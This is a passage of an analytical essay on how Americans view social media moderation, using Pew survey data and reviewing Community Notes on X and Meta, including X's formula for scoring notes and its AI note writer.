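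These episodes matter even though they were few. A platform that handled a million ordinary posts fairly and one major election story unfairly could do real political damage, and an average over 9,000 users would not reveal it. But a few bad decisions don't show how often the companies treated conservatives worse than liberals who had done the same thing. The episodes also can't have created the belief in censorship, which 85% of Republicans already held in 2018. They may well have strengthened it, since the share answering "very likely" rose between 2020 and 2022.

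Aaron Smith, who wrote Pew's 2018 study, suggested two other reasons for the Republican figure in an interview with Fortune (2018). Republicans tend to be more sceptical of large institutions, including universities and the news media, and conservative commentators had been attacking the technology industry. Both reasons are plausible and would help explain why unsure Republicans leaned so far towards "happening" in 2021, but neither is evidence for or against the commentators' claims.

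### Different values or different facts?

Republicans and Democrats might disagree about what to do with false posts even when they agree on which posts are false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested this by showing people false headlines that favoured one party or the other. Among those who agreed a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship. Two people could therefore see a platform remove the same false post, and only one would answer "yes" to Pew's question. This is the most direct explanation of the party gap because it doesn't assume that companies are biased or that respondents are misinformed, but it can't explain why most Democrats also saw censorship.

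Atreja and colleagues got a different result. Liberals and conservatives wanted platforms to act on about the same number of articles, though each side wanted somewhat more action on articles from the other side's sources. The researchers had considered whether conservatives would want action on fewer articles if they care more about free speech even when it does harm. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Atreja and colleagues counted the articles on which a majority of each group wanted action, and many of those articles weren't false. Their raters had also spent time looking for evidence, which most people scrolling through Facebook don't do.

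In June 2020, most Republicans disapproved of labels even though a label leaves the post up, so removal was probably not their main objection. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020) reports that 71% of Republicans disapproved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 73% of Democrats approved. For posts by ordinary users, 34% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats approved of labels. Asking about labels and removal separately in 2021 would have made the answers clearer, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap between the parties.

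In Atreja and colleagues' study, after judging articles for themselves, conservatives were willing to have platforms act on as many of them as liberals were. In Pew's 2020 survey, the companies made the judgments, and half of Republicans had no confidence at all that the companies could tell which posts deserved a label, compared with 11% of Democrats. The comparison is only suggestive because the study used Mechanical Turk workers, who aren't a national sample. But it points to an objection that is at least partly about who decides, which a more accurate program would do little to answer.

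## Whom do Americans trust to decide what is false?

Most Americans did not trust social media companies to decide what is false. In November 2021, Pew asked how much confidence people had that the companies would use computer programs "appropriately" to determine what information on their sites is false. Rainie and colleagues report that 3% had a great deal of confidence, 24% a fair amount, 43% not too much and 30% none at all. Most Democrats thought the programs were a good idea, but 63% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the companies to use them appropriately, as did 84% of Republicans.

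"Appropriately" is a vague word, so the 72% with little or no confidence did not necessarily expect the companies to use the programs unfairly. Some respondents may have doubted that the companies would treat both parties alike, while others may have doubted that they could build a program that works.

In a separate question about AI in general, Pew asked all 10,260 respondents whether people can design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions in complex situations. 30% said it was possible, 28% said it was not and 41% were not sure. The confidence question was a forced choice, so people who didn't know may have chosen "not too much confidence". The 30% with no confidence at all are therefore a safer count of the people who actively distrusted the companies.

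### Who should set the standards?

Although 72% of adults had little or no confidence in the companies, 51% said the companies should play a major role in setting standards for how they use the programs. Those shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of adults must have been in both groups. Fewer adults wanted a major role for social media users (46%) or federal government agencies (40%).

Respondents rated each group separately, so they could give a major role to all three, and many gave it to more than one. Pew didn't offer courts, fact-checkers or independent experts as options. A person who distrusts Facebook may distrust the government more. Among Republicans, 42% wanted a major role for the companies, but only 27% wanted one for federal agencies. Democrats were more likely to want a major role for both, at 58% for the companies and 51% for the agencies.

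Some people may also think that whoever runs a technology should help write its rules. When Pew asked the same respondents about police use of facial recognition, 51% wanted the police departments that use it to have a major role in writing the rules, the same share as for social media companies. But the party pattern was reversed, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to want a major role for the police (56% against 45%). Republicans' reluctance about social media companies was therefore probably a response to those companies rather than to self-regulation.

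Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating these programs or not far enough. A majority (53%) worried more that it would not go far enough, and 44% that it would go too far. Among Democrats, 63% worried more about too little regulation, compared with 42% of Republicans. The partisan split was almost the same for police facial recognition (62% and 40%), which suggests that many people were giving their general view of government regulation.

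A person who wants more regulation doesn't necessarily want companies to act against more false posts. Someone who thinks Facebook censors conservatives might want a law to stop it, and would also say that the government won't go far enough.

### Should anyone restrict false information?

Another series of Pew surveys addresses this question more directly. Respondents choose between restricting false information online, even if that limits freedom of information, and protecting that freedom, even if that lets people publish false information. They answer separately for the US government and for technology companies.

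The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose restriction. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *More Americans now say government should take steps to restrict false information*, *Most Americans favor restrictions on false information, violent content online* (2023) and *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025). The Republican figure for 2021 comes from Calvert's *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (2025).

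| Survey | President | Government: all adults | Government: Republicans | Government: Democrats | Tech companies: all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | 39 | At most 40 | 40 | 56 |
| July–August 2021 | Biden | 48 | 28 | 65 | 59 |
| June 2023 | Biden | 55 | 39 | 70 | 65 |
| February–March 2025 | Trump | 51 | 43 | 58 | 60 |

In every survey, more people wanted restrictions from the companies than from the government. In one survey, 59% of adults wanted the companies to restrict false information. Three months later, Pew found that 72% had little or no confidence in how the companies would use their programs. Unless opinion moved a lot in between, at least about three in ten adults must have held both views.

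The decline after 2023 came from Democrats. Their support for government restrictions dropped by 12 points, which alone would lower the national figure by about six points, but a small rise among Republicans offset part of this. Democrats' support for restrictions by technology companies fell from 81% to 73%, while Republicans' support barely changed (48% to 47%).

Calvert's explanation is that people trust the government to police falsehoods when their own party holds the White House. This fits Democrats fairly well. Their support was highest under Biden and lower under Trump, though in 2025 it was still 18 points above its level in Trump's first term. The explanation fits Republicans less well. Their support fell after Biden took office, but it then rose by 11 points while he was still president. It rose by only 4 more after Trump returned, which could be chance.

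The answers about companies are a harder test of the theory, because the president doesn't run social media companies. Democrats' support for companies restricting false information also fell, by 8 points. Pew also asked about extremely violent content in 2023 and 2025. Democrats' support for restricting it fell by 15 points for restrictions by the government and 18 points for restrictions by companies. Republicans' support for companies restricting violent content fell by 10 points, although their party had just won the presidency.

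Who holds the White House probably matters, but it isn't the only factor. Some Democrats may have lost trust in Meta after it relaxed its rules just before Trump's inauguration, or people in both parties may have become less supportive of restrictions. Four surveys are too few to separate these explanations.

By June 2026, Republicans (71%) and Democrats (69%) were almost equally likely to say that social media companies have too much political power, according to *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power*. Of all adults, 69% said so, while St. Aubin reports that 22% thought the companies had about the right amount and 6% not enough. The parties differed more on news organisations, which 69% of Republicans but only 43% of Democrats considered too powerful. Some professional fact-checkers work for news organisations, so giving fact-checkers the final say on what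 is false would probably please Democrats more than Republicans.

### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta decided to replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Twitter had begun testing this system in January 2021, ten months before Pew's survey.

To find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, X's program tries to predict every rating, using a method that Li and Bakker explain. In simplified form:

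predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program calculates each rater's position from the pattern of past ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. The positions closely match the political left and right.

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, and left-wing raters have a position of −1 and right-wing raters +1. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a slant of −0.5 can account for all the ratings, so the note gets a helpfulness score of zero, even if nine in ten raters are on the left. If both sides give another note an average of 0.8, its slant is zero and its helpfulness is 0.3. X shows only notes whose helpfulness passes a threshold.

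The program also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear. Only about 10% of notes on X are ever published, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*.

### Notes written by AI

X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 its own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes shown. These figures come from X's Community Notes team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Outsiders can also run AI writers, but they play a much smaller part. DiResta, who built one, writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

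X's note writer starts with posts where users have requested a note or asked Grok whether something is true. A program predicts which of these posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and each draft up to three notes, and other programs discard drafts that users would probably rate badly. If a submitted note gets poor ratings, X's note writer withdraws it.

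The writer learns from what raters have approved before, which is not quite the same as what is true. Among posts with a published note, 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people felt no need to write an alternative, but it could also mean that nobody had time.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which further mixes the work of AI and people. Grok drafts a note, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

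### Are notes as good as fact-checks?

The notes that appear on X seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But accurate notes are easier to write about health, because there are good official sources to cite. The notes' accuracy also doesn't help with false posts that never get one.

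Community Notes is weaker on coverage, especially at Meta. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. AFP's selection is not a random sample of false posts, and users may be correcting posts that AFP did not check.

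Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Facebook's own earlier figures. In 2020, Facebook put warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content in about eight months, or over 700,000 a day, because programs copied each fact-checker's label onto matching posts. Meta now publishes about 240 notes a day. Each note would have to appear on about 6,000 posts to double the 2020 rate, so Meta is probably leaving the copies out of its comparison.

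Meta's other numbers are less impressive than they look. It reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which Mündges calculates as 0.036 published notes per contributor. It also says that over 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026, but that counts anyone who saw even one note that month.

In the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, Meta published at least 6,519 Community Notes, about a quarter of them on US politics. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected the notes and found that many gave opinions or unnecessary context, but some corrected politicians, whose false posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Outsiders can't easily check much more because Meta so far publishes only a page of about 40 recent notes. It had promised its Oversight Board, which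 reviews its moderation decisions, data comparable to X's.

Speed matters because a note can't undo the sharing that came before it. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. Notes from the AI writer that Li and Bakker tested usually came late, because X didn't let AI writers see a post until enough users had flagged it. X now gives writers with a good record earlier access to posts, and its own AI writer wrote the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with others.

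Drolsbach and colleagues, again cited by the X team, found that people trusted a note explaining what was wrong with a post more than a generic warning. AI-written notes can also win approval from both sides. When Li and Bakker compared ratings only from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18). But those raters had volunteered for Community Notes, and people who think the system is rigged are unlikely to sign up.

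Outside the US, Meta still uses fact-checkers. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that the public can't see the notes during the test and that professional fact-checking continues there for now. The Oversight Board and a network of 47 fact-checking organisations have asked Meta not to replace fact-checkers with notes, but Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, writes that the company is suggesting it could.

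### Which of the 2021 answers still apply?

Of Pew's findings, the wish for a mix of people and programs applies most directly to AI-written notes that people rate, since they involve both. But Pew didn't specify which people, and a respondent who was thinking of trained fact-checkers might not be satisfied with volunteer raters.

Pew asked about setting standards for the programs, and 46% wanted users to have a major role. This doesn't measure support for Community Notes, where raters judge individual notes and the company chooses the formula that turns their ratings into a decision.

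The preference for accuracy over speed (69% to 28%) applies only partly to notes. Waiting for opposing sides to agree leaves some false posts up without a correction, which most people said they would accept. But in Pew's question, the risk of moving too fast was that accurate information would be removed, whereas a mistaken note leaves the post up. People might therefore accept more mistakes in notes than in removals, so their answers about wrongful removal are little evidence of how they would judge notes.

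The lack of confidence in the companies is still relevant, but for a different reason. In 2021 people were judging whether companies would use programs appropriately to determine what is false. Users now have more say in that decision, and X publishes its formula and ratings data, so a sceptic can check how it was reached. Meta's critics have much less information to check. X's formula selects the notes, and X also runs the AI that writes about half of them, which Pew's respondents had no reason to expect.
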